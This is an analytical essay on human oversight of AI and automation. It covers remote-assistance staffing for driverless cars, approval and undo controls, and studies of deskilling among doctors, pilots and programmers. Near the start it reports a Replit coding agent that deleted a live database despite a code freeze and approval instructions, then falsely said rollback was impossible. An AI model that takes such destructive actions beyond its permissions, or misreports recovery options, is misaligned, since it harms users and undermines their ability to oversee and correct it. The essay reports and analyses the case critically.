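In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent made by the software company Replit. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025). Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the running system. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reports that the agent also had instructions to wait for human approval and to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

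No operator could have noticed the deletion, understood it and stopped it while it was running, so protection had to come before or after the command. Lemkin thought he had protection beforehand, but the approval rule and the freeze were only instructions to the agent, and nothing in the software blocked the command. In Baum and Laux's terms, Lemkin believed he was a gate, but the process could go ahead without him.

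When Lemkin asked the agent about restoring the deleted data, it wrongly replied that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway and recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the company had backups and a one-click way to restore them, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. Lemkin told Fortune that next time he would challenge such an answer. The drug cabinet had a similar flaw, because only the frozen computer could show what was in the drawers. Operators need a way to check the damage and the recovery options without relying on the failed system.

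The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", and many headlines repeated this. A language model's account of its own mistake is poor evidence of the cause, because the model generates that account the same way it generates any other text.

Replit's most useful fix was to separate the development database from the live one, which Masad said would prevent such deletions "categorically" (Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*). The agent then can't reach live data during development, so a bad command destroys only test data and the user doesn't have to catch it in time. The company also promised an enforced code freeze, better rollbacks and a planning mode in which the agent can't change anything. None of this protects a user who later gives the agent access to live data because the task requires it.

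### Approval, interruption and undo

Requiring approval before an action gives the operator the most time, because the harm cannot start until somebody approves it. But the operator has to predict what the action will do from a description of it, which can be hard even for experts, as the engineers in the Apache outage found.

Approving actions also takes attention. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in an afternoon, and three of them could destroy data. At ten seconds each, checking them all takes over half an hour, and by the hundredth the user is probably clicking without reading. In Anthropic's data, experienced users of Claude Code often turned on automatic approval. If the software asked only about the three dangerous actions, the user could spend several minutes on each and still save time. But someone would have to identify the dangerous actions beforehand, and the list would sometimes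 be wrong.

Interruption takes less attention when all goes well, but it depends on speed more than the other methods do. The operator has to be watching at the right moment, recognise the problem from what is visible and reach a control that works before the harm is done. It suits failures that develop over minutes or hours, such as an agent that has misunderstood a task and is steadily building the wrong thing, but it could not have saved Lemkin's database.

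An interruption also has to last. The 737 MAX pilots could interrupt MCAS at any time, but it reactivated five seconds later. Stopping must also leave the system in a safe state. Pilots who disconnect an automatic system still have to fly the aircraft, while a programmer can usually halt an agent and take time to think. Even so, halting an agent halfway through a database migration may leave some records in the old format and some in the new.

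An operator who can reverse an action has more time to stop a failure, because the harm becomes serious only when reversal is no longer possible, which may be days later. The operator needs to find out by then that something went wrong, know that the action can be reversed and decide how far back to go, but doesn't need to predict anything or watch the agent work.

A rollback can erase legitimate work along with the failure. Replit's rollback returns the whole development environment to an earlier point, undoing the user's later edits, database changes and the agent's record of the conversation since then, according to The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database*. A deleted database is a fairly easy case because people notice the loss quickly. Suppose instead that an agent had altered one customer address in a hundred, and nobody noticed for three weeks. A full rollback would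 fix the addresses but erase three weeks of orders. Someone would instead have to compare the old and new records and repair them one by one, and some parcels would already have gone to the wrong houses.

Undo also doesn't help once an action has taken effect outside the system, as when an agent has sent an email or paid an invoice, or a nurse has given a drug. Requiring approval before such actions is worth the attention it takes, provided that the software enforces it and the person approving has time to check the action.

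## How many people does a deployed AI system need behind it?

When many machines share a few operators, a machine that needs help may have to wait until an operator is free. This delays stopping a failure, however good the controls are. How long the machine waits depends on how many machines each operator serves, how often those machines need help, and whether they need it at the same time.

Driverless taxis are a good case to study because Waymo has published both the size of its fleet and the number of people supporting it. Its *Advice, not control* (February 2026) reported that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one agent for every 43 vehicles. Since a week has 168 hours, keeping 70 agents on duty takes about 300 people working 40 hours each, or one employee for every ten vehicles.

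### What the agents do

When a Waymo car's software meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a request, and a free agent with the right training picks it up. The agent answers a question or suggests a path, then returns to the pool to wait for a request from another car. Some requests are simple, such as checking whether the car is clean, and others involve finding a way around an obstacle. The car keeps driving itself during the exchange and can reject the advice.

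A more senior team in the United States deals with collisions, talks to the police and arranges towing. Agents can also help contain the effects of a crash. After a Waymo car hit a pupil in Santa Monica, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the side of the road, according to the NTSB.

Companies differ in how much they let remote human agents do. Tesla allows them to drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour as a last resort. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, does not allow remote driving. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) adds that a truck has to stay safe even if nobody answers its request for help, for example by pulling off the freeway.

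Waymo can operate with one agent for every 43 vehicles, or about 0.02 per vehicle, only because the vehicles drive themselves. Remote driving requires far more staff. In *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023), losses rose steeply when there were fewer than 0.6 remote drivers per truck.

### What the companies would not tell the Senate

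In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox about their remote assistance. All seven refused to disclose how often remote agents intervene, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

Markey's office also found that the average one-way delay, the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the agent, ranged from 100 milliseconds to at least 300. Markey had asked for more useful figures, the average and longest times from a car's request until a person starts to deal with it. In the published letters, only Waymo described the whole wait. It put the average at "a matter of seconds", including the agent's time to review the request and reply, but gave no worst case. The worst case matters most for staffing, because a fast connection is little help to a car with hundreds of others ahead of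 it in the queue.

In its letter to Markey, Waymo said it withheld the number of requests partly because competitors could learn from it. It also said the number would mislead, because the car resolves the vast majority of requests by itself before an agent replies. The second reason is a fair objection to counting every request, but Waymo could have published the number that agents answered. It already tracks requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing.

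Senator Markey's office (2026) asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate and said the senator was working on legislation that would include reporting requirements.

### The fan-out formula

Robotics researchers have a simple way to estimate how many machines one person can handle. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its "neglect time", the time it can be left alone before its performance drops too far. The number of robots one person can operate is the fan-out:

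fan-out = time a machine can be left alone / time each intervention takes + 1

If a robot can work alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, the operator can look after nine other robots before the first one needs help again, so the fan-out is ten. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) gives the same formula in a slightly different form and cites earlier work in which one person commanded eight to twelve robots.

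Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* notes that a designer can raise the number of robots one person can manage by making the robots more independent or each interaction shorter. But the formula doesn't guarantee that people can keep up. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that Olsen and Wood found diminishing returns after about eight robots in a search task with simulated robots.

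Engineers still use the measure. *FleetScape* (2026) timed pilots supervising drones and found that each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. Launching a recharged drone took about 5 seconds and replanning a route about 51. Those timings imply roughly ten drones per pilot. The paper counted the time a pilot needs to understand the situation as part of the interaction. Remote assistance agents need this time too, since each request may come from a different car on an unfamiliar street.

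If each Waymo car ran alone for 59 minutes and then needed one minute of help, one agent could serve 60 cars (a fan-out of 60), and 50 agents could serve 3,000. The real figures are secret, and older data are a poor substitute. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites an estimate by Goodall that 19,072 remote operators, working in shifts, could support all driving in the United States. Goodall assumed five minutes of help for every 397 hours of driving, based on how often Waymo's test cars disengaged from automated driving in California in 2018.

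At that rate, 3,000 cars running day and night would keep less than one agent busy, but Waymo has 70 on duty. Some of the 70 are a reserve, and agents do small jobs, such as cleanliness checks, that would not have counted as disengagements. Even so, the cars almost certainly request help far more often than the 2018 figure implies.

Fan-out's bigger weakness is that it relies on averages. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that one person helping ten robots would be busy between 8.5% and 31% of the time, depending on the robots' task. The paper warns that these averages put no limit on how many alerts could come at once or how long a robot might wait.

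### When requests come together

An example shows how much this matters. The fleet size and the 70 agents are Waymo's, but all the other numbers are invented.

Suppose each of the 3,000 vehicles needs one minute of help an hour. Fifty requests arrive each minute, so about 50 agents are busy and 20 are free. If cars need help independently, 20 is a generous reserve. The number of requests will mostly stay between 36 and 64 a minute and exceed 70 less than 1% of the time.

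Suppose instead that the same requests arrive in groups of ten, because ten cars tend to reach the same closed road together. The fan-out and the average of 50 requests a minute are unchanged, but requests now exceed 70 a minute about 13% of the time.

In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) worked out how to staff a remote support centre for self-driving cars when requests come in batches. Their method calculates the probability that demand will exceed capacity, so that a company can add staff until the risk is acceptably low. In their model, each batch comes from one car, which sends several possible versions of the next few moments to several people at once. Even with this extra work, they found remote support much more efficient than putting a safety driver in every car.

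A power cut across a city could produce a far larger batch. Suppose requests triple to 150 a minute. The agents can handle 70 a minute, so the queue grows by 80 a minute. After ten minutes, about 800 vehicles are waiting, and the last will wait more than eleven minutes for one minute of help.

Even if requests then fall back to 50 a minute, the agents can reduce the queue by only 20 a minute, so clearing it takes another 40 minutes.

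This calculation is slightly too pessimistic because waiting cars do not send new requests. With that correction, about 600 cars would be waiting after ten minutes. If the surge continued, the queue would stop growing once about half the fleet had stopped.

A team of agents can become saturated with little warning. If demand rose by a fifth, to 60 requests a minute, passengers would hardly notice. Above 70 a minute, the queue would keep growing even with every agent working as fast as before.

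### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a human agent before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the outage caused "a concentrated spike in these requests". The requests backed up, and some cars waited for answers on already congested streets. The company eventually paused its service.

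City officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. Other accounts report a similar number of stopped cars, but one car could have stopped more than once.

The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that at least three of the cars got in the way of emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. People had to retrieve more than 60 cars by hand, and in at least two cases the city's first responders did it.

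Waymo's telephone line for first responders also backed up. One 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), and the city's dispatchers made 31 calls in all, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. This probably made the first queue harder to manage, because firefighters and dispatchers could not get through to tell Waymo which of its stopped cars were blocking an ambulance.

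Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the event an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars, according to Fortune (2025). Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suspected poor systems for sorting and assigning requests, which can make delays grow beyond what a shortage of agents would cause. Some of the robotaxis were blocking others. In a jam, unlike in the invented example, a correct answer from an agent may not free a car, because the car can't move until the one in front does. Agents who take requests in order of arrival may spend much of their time on blocked cars.

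Smith also considered whether the cars had lost their wireless connection or had rejected everything the agents suggested. Waymo's account is more consistent with the backlog explanation, but outsiders cannot check it. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company's representatives declined to disclose the ratio of remote operators to cars, how long the cars had blocked traffic or when Waymo would increase its capacity. Outsiders therefore cannot work out whether 100 or 300 agents would have been enough that night.

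Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of requests. Its cars now receive information about regional outages so that they can cross junctions with failed traffic lights more decisively. The company also said it had improved its staffing for major incidents, given its hotline staff more training and begun to sort problems by priority.

Waymo introduced the confirmation requests out of caution during its early deployment. Each request was reasonable in itself, and agents had kept up with them in smaller outages. But a check that takes a minute of someone's time requires many agents when a thousand cars need it in the same hour. Removing the check means relying on the car to handle a dark junction on its own. The 7,000 crossings provide some evidence that it can, though Waymo has not disclosed how many involved an agent.

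### A prompt answer that was wrong

A quick answer from remote assistance can also lead a car into a mistake. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one case. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

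Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles passed the bus, including one that had been following the Waymo. But Waymo already knew its cars had trouble with school buses. It had issued a recall in December after Texas officials reported at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026).

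Every company had assured Markey that its cars would ignore dangerous advice from an agent, but Markey's report cites the Austin case as a reason to doubt this. The assurance is more convincing when the car can check the advice with its own sensors. If an agent suggests a path and a cyclist is in the way, the car can detect the cyclist and refuse. In Austin, the car had sent an agent a question that its own software could not settle, so it had little basis for rejecting the agent's answer.

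The report also raises the question of whether the agent had a US driving licence or was working with outdated pictures. A missing US licence seems unlikely to be the problem, since the Waymo agents who need only a foreign licence work in the Philippines. The NTSB's account does not explain the agent's answer.

Staffing could affect the quality of agents' answers as well as the wait for them. In the fan-out formula, an agent who answers in 30 seconds instead of 60 can serve almost twice as many cars, so a company that is short of agents has a reason to push them to answer faster. Waymo measures its agents on both correctness and handling time. There is no public evidence that this agent was in a hurry, but the agent might have seen the stop arms after looking for a few more seconds.

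### Call centres and code review

A company can also create a shortage by cutting staff before it knows how much work an AI system will take over. In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot to answer calls. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank reversed the cuts, apologised and admitted that it had not properly considered whether it still needed the roles.

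Even by the bank's own figure, the saving looks small. Two thousand calls a week spread over 45 jobs is about nine calls per person per working day. A bot is also likely to take the simplest calls first, which leaves staff with the longer, harder ones. The bank was fortunate that the shortage was easy to see. Customers were waiting, the union objected, and the people whose jobs were at risk had not yet been replaced.

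Programmers who review AI-written code face a less visible version of the problem. He and colleagues, in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests per developer did double. (A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it goes in.)

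Suppose a developer reviews ten changes a week and spends half an hour on each. If the number of changes doubles, the developer can spend ten hours a week on reviews instead of five, give each change fifteen minutes, or let the queue grow. The first option takes time from other work, including understanding the system well enough to repair it.

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is good evidence that reviewers were not approving bad code without proper checks. But if that share stayed at, say, 2% while the number of changes doubled, somebody would have to notice and reverse twice as many changes. Like an override log, the reversal figures also leave out any fault that nobody has noticed yet.

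Delays do less immediate harm in code review than in remote assistance for cars, but a shortage of reviewers can be harder to notice. A car that waits in a junction for a remote agent blocks the road at once, which makes the shortage obvious. A code change can sit in a queue for a day without hurting anyone, but reviewers under pressure can hide the shortage by reading less carefully to clear the queue.

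### The case for lean staffing

Staffing for rare surges in requests is expensive. To handle the tripled requests in the invented example, Waymo would need 150 agents on duty instead of 70. Keeping 80 more agents on duty around the clock would take more than 330 extra full-time employees, most of whom would have nothing to do until the next disaster. The company might prevent more trouble by spending the same money on improving the cars.

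Cars also need less help as they improve. Waymo told Markey that improvements had "materially reduced" the number of requests per mile and that it expected this to continue. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022, but now accounted for about 6%. These shares don't show whether the total fell, but they suggest that engineers can nearly eliminate one kind of request.

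There is also a safety argument against requiring one agent for every five cars. Waymo reports that over its first 127 million miles without a driver, its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers have in the same areas. If that holds, the requirement could do harm by raising fares and leaving more people in cars with human drivers. A stalled taxi is usually only a nuisance, and avoiding many serious crashes could easily outweigh a few nights of stalled taxis.

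These are strong arguments against a large permanent reserve, but cutting staff as ordinary requests fall can leave a company less able to handle a surge. Suppose that better software halves the ordinary requests, so that 25 agents are busy instead of 50, and the company cuts its staff from 70 to 35, keeping the same proportion in reserve. Service on a normal day is as good as before, which, as with the law of fluency, makes the remaining reserve look unnecessary. If the next power cut still produces 150 requests a minute, the queue will grow by 115 a minute instead of 80. Waymo has told Markey that its staffing levels "will change accordingly" as requests fall.

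The trap arises only if improvements reduce everyday requests more than they reduce requests in a crisis. Waymo's update for power cuts should help in the next power cut, but the next crisis may be of another kind. On 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymo cars became stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks, and stalled robotaxis blocked key streets after the show, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). This time the difficulty was crowds and heavy traffic. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that as the company expands to more cities, its cars keep meeting situations they are not prepared for.

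Waymo's fleet is growing too. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) put it at around 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in October. If Waymo still had 70 agents on duty, each would cover about 60 cars.

Companies have cheaper ways to prepare for a surge in requests than keeping idle agents. Zoox monitors its agents' workload and, when it gets too high, will take robotaxis out of service, call in more staff or move requests to another centre, according to its letter to Markey. Withdrawing cars loses some fares but keeps the queue from growing. The company has to do it early, because cars already on the road still need help to get home. Companies can also make waiting less harmful, as Aurora does by having its trucks pull over. This works well on a freeway with a wide shoulder but less well on a dark, jammed street where hundreds of cars need a place to stop at once.

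A legal minimum number of agents per car would be a crude safeguard, since the same ratio can be ample on one day and far too low on another. A maximum waiting time would let companies choose between more agents, better cars and a smaller service. A 2024 California law already sets one for first responders, requiring operators of driverless cars to staff a telephone line by July 2026 that connects them to a person within 30 seconds. A similar limit for the cars' own requests would need to apply on the worst nights as well as on average, and companies would have to publish the waiting times they now keep private.

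## Does working with AI weaken the skill needed to catch its failures?

Having enough operators on duty helps only if they can still do the work that the AI usually does for them. Working with AI could undermine that ability in three ways. Operators may lose their skills, which researchers call deskilling. Newcomers may never acquire those skills, because the AI does the tasks they would have learned them from. Operators may also pick up the AI's mistakes, by learning to focus on the same things and miss the same problems.

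Bainbridge expected that plant operators would lose their skills and that their successors would never develop them. Researchers have only recently begun to measure whether this happens to people who work with AI.

### Endoscopists on days without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can analyse the video live and mark possible growths. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined how well doctors who regularly used such a system performed without it.

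Four Polish centres introduced the AI in late 2021 as part of a trial. The system switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 procedures after the introduction, when the doctors were still getting used to the system. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years of experience on average.

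The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) before the AI arrived and in 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards. The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. The doctors found advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, about as often as before, at roughly six per 100 colonoscopies.

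The timing of the AI's introduction wasn't randomised, and all four centres introduced it within three weeks of each other, so anything else that changed that winter could look like an effect of AI. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for diagnostic patients from their waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The doctors may have been seeing a different mix of people, though they weren't necessarily busier, since the new patients may have taken the places that screening had used. The reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients, and the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

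Results from the days with AI add to the doubt. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients on those days, a lower rate than before they had any AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already worsened. But a change in patients would explain the figures just as well. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, the rates with and without AI would both be low, and AI would have added about three percentage points to what the doctors could find alone.

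The drop was also uneven. Five women, whose detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, accounted for roughly two-thirds of it. The rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls. As the researchers acknowledge, unusually high rates tend to move back towards the average even without AI.

Marcin Romańczyk and Krzysztof Budzyń, who led the work, chose a short period with their colleagues so that little else would have time to change. They argue that the skills of such experienced doctors are unlikely to shift much in a few months. But if the skill is that stable, a few months of using AI on some days probably didn't destroy it. The doctors may still have been able to find the adenomas but searched less carefully. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the results were a surprise and that over-reliance on AI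 might be part of the cause. A lapse of attention should be easier to reverse than a lost skill, but it is just as bad for the patients examined in the meantime.

The journal later printed several letters about the study, including one from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025). Budzyń, Romańczyk and their co-author Yuichi Mori replied that they had meant the study to generate hypotheses, and called for trials "to determine whether this effect is genuine".

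### The Norwegian trial

Mori also worked on a Norwegian trial that found no such effect, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). The trial followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they had it and after it was removed, and measured how often each doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

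The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of patients before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the less experienced doctors' rate after AI was no better or worse than their rate before it. Of the 13 doctors, six got worse, five improved and two stayed about the same.

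The trial cannot rule out a moderate loss of skill, because the experienced doctors' results are compatible with anything from a fall of about five points to a small rise. The trial also had no comparison group that worked without AI throughout, so extra practice over the years of the trial could have hidden some decline. The experienced doctors gained nothing measurable from the AI, and if they mostly ignored it, they had little reason to lose skill.

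Pedersen and colleagues think the timing explains why the two studies disagree. The Norwegian doctors no longer had AI when the researchers tested them, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Any deskilling might therefore be temporary. Even temporary deskilling matters for operators who have to catch failures, because the AI is seldom withdrawn for months before it fails. Operators who suddenly have to work without it have probably used it very recently, like the Polish doctors.

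Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in unassisted detection over three years, which prompted an editorial titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. Pedersen and colleagues point out that three years of ordinary learning could have masked a loss of skill in this study too. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one.

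All three studies tested doctors working without AI, so none tested whether the doctors had become worse at noticing growths that the AI missed while it was running.

### What airline pilots kept

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer, and some of their skills seem to last better than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, switching off different parts of the automation. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying experience. A copilot working with the researchers followed the pilots' instructions but gave no advice.

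The pilots still flew well by hand, although only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows which way to steer) off. With both off, they kept to their assigned course on 47 of 48 occasions while arriving at the airport, and to their assigned altitude on 43 of 48. These results were not significantly worse than with the autopilot.

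The pilots did much worse at navigation. The researchers turned off the flight management computer, which normally keeps track of the route, and had the pilots navigate by radio beacons, which none of them had been practising. Only one pilot got through the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Seven were off by at least two nautical miles in locating the point where they had to abandon the landing, and three flew below the minimum safe altitude for the approach.

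Almost all the pilots could still tune a beacon and fly to it. They made their serious errors when they did not check the chart, work out where they were and decide what had to happen next. Casner described keeping track of all this as "flat-out intellectual work" in Inside Science.

The researchers also made instruments fail after disabling the system that would normally warn the pilots. In all but one case the pilots said aloud that something was wrong. But when the altimeter was faulty, only 11 of the 16 compared it with the others in the cockpit, and 12 strayed from their altitude. When the airspeed readings were false, 15 pilots slowed down until the stall warning went off, and half of them set it off at least four times. The pilots were good at noticing the failures, and most eventually diagnosed them, but often too slowly to contain them.

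Casner and colleagues had no earlier test of the same pilots, so they could not measure how much anyone had declined. Navigating alone by radio beacon may always have been harder than holding a course. In 1971 Mengelkoch and colleagues trained people to fly on instruments and tested them before and after four months without flying. The trainees' control of the aircraft held up, but their memory for procedures and ability to keep track of the flight became significantly worse.

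About every two minutes, Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of .56) and set off more stall warnings (.76). The researchers suggest that whether pilots keep their skill depends on whether they follow along while the computer navigates. This evidence is tentative because the study had only 16 pilots, and attentive people may simply be better at navigating, with or without automation.

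The difference between manual and mental skills matters because AI mostly takes over judgement. The night nurse's dashboard, for example, takes over chart reading but leaves the hands-on care. The pilots got worse at working out what was going on, a skill operators need to diagnose a failure. Colonoscopy fits this pattern less well, because spotting a growth on a moving image may be more like scanning instruments, which the pilots could still do, than like navigating. This is another reason to suspect that the Polish doctors lost concentration more than skill.

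### Learning to program with an assistant

Pilots and endoscopists had learned their skills before the automation arrived. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested what happens when people use AI while they learn. They randomly assigned 52 programmers to complete two tasks with or without an AI assistant. The tasks used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of the programmers had used before. Both groups could search the web. The assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, could write the full solution on request.

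Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group that had used AI averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to InfoQ (2026). The gap was widest on debugging, or finding and explaining errors, which Anthropic calls crucial for detecting faulty AI-written code. The AI group had not finished the earlier task significantly faster, because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. Anthropic's researchers ran the experiment, and the company sells a coding agent, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

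Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned from its mistakes. The typical programmer in that group ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group. Many of the extra errors came from misunderstanding the Trio library, so the programmers had to learn how it works to fix them.

The researchers then watched recordings of the AI group and found six ways of using the assistant:

| What people did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
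|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then left the coding to the AI | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had the AI repeatedly find or check errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

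The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, close to the group without AI, while the 12 in the bottom three averaged about 33%. Retyping the AI's code instead of pasting it made no notable difference, so effort helped only if it went into understanding.

However, people chose how to use the assistant, and the groups are tiny. Those who asked about concepts may already have been more curious or better at programming, so telling others to ask such questions would then help less than the table implies. The random assignment supports only the overall difference between working with and without AI. The quiz also came right after about half an hour of work, so nobody knows how much of the gap would remain after months on the job. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to harm skills more than a chat assistant does because agents leave the user less to do, and Mitchell and colleagues share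 this concern.

Other studies of learners found similar results, with exceptions. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles in which people who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone. People also asked for more help when it cost them less. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) tracked 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. A practice pattern associated with AI was correlated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those on the rosters of elite contests. The elite programmers may have used AI to supplement their practice rather than replace it.

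*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in their later independent colonoscopies, though the study included only six endoscopists. This may be because a trainee endoscopist using AI still performs the whole examination, whereas a programmer who pastes in a finished solution skips most of the practice.

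*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that in experiments, AI help has repeatedly left people's unaided ability unchanged or lower, but that there is no proof yet that it is eroding learning across whole professions. Companies mostly track how much workers produce with AI, which is little guide to what newcomers could do without it.

### Surgeons who no longer need a second pair of hands

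Unlike the programmers, who could decide how to use the assistant, surgical trainees lost practice because of a choice others made. Matt Beane, now at the University of California, Santa Barbara, spent two years observing traditional and robotic surgery at five hospitals and interviewed people at 13 more for *Shadow Learning* (2018).

A traditional open operation usually needs four hands, so the surgeon has to let the trainee take part. With a surgical robot, one surgeon controls four arms from a console and can do the whole operation alone. (The robot is not an AI system and does not operate by itself.) Trainees either held a tool that cleared smoke and fluid or watched from a second console. When they did operate, surgeons kept correcting them where everyone could hear and taking back the controls, which Beane calls "helicopter" teaching. Trainees got "ten to twenty times less practice",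 Beane said in UC Santa Barbara's *Shining a Light on Shadow Learning* (2020), and many finished their training licensed to use the robot but without crucial skills.

The few trainees who became good at robotic surgery learned in ways their profession discouraged. Some specialised in robotics during medical school, at the expense of general training. Others spent long hours on simulators and watching operations on YouTube, or took on robotic operations with little expert supervision. These methods all have drawbacks, and operating with little supervision puts patients at some risk.

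This happened without any surgeon having to decide to stop teaching, because the machine let each of them operate without a trainee's help. The same could happen in an office where senior programmers give a coding agent the small repairs they used to give to juniors. The work would get done faster, and the shortage of people who can debug it would appear only years later. Better advice to juniors on how to use AI wouldn't help much, because the senior programmers' agent would be doing the repairs that juniors used to practice on.

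Beane's earlier thesis, *Operating in the shadows*, compared operations using well-maintained robots with operations using an unreliable, poorly maintained one. Patients did just as well with the unreliable robot because experienced surgical teams did extra work, which often went unnoticed. A hospital whose trainees rarely operate may find it harder to compensate in this way once its older surgeons retire.

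### Learning the machine's mistakes

A person could keep practising and stay attentive but still become a worse check on an AI system by learning to miss the same things it misses. Suppose an AI misses 10% of growths and a doctor misses 20%. If their misses are unrelated, only 2% of growths get past both. If the doctor has learned to overlook everything the AI overlooks, 10% get past both. The doctor's own miss rate could still be 20%, so an ordinary skills test would show no change.

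In another letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov give reasons to expect something like this. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes travelled over less of the image when AI was on, and they more often mistook normal tissue for polyps. Levartovsky and Kopylov conclude that users start looking for the AI's marks instead of for polyps. They also warn that AI has helped much less with serrated polyps, which look quite different from ordinary adenomas. A trainee who learns from the marks would see many examples of adenomas but few of serrated polyps.

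It is still a hypothesis that people go on making these errors without the AI. Troya and colleagues saw the errors while the AI was running, so their study does not show this. The Polish study does not settle it either, because its main measure excluded sessile serrated lesions. A proper test would train people with an AI known to miss certain things, then take the AI away and check whether they miss the same things.

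### Which skills can safely go?

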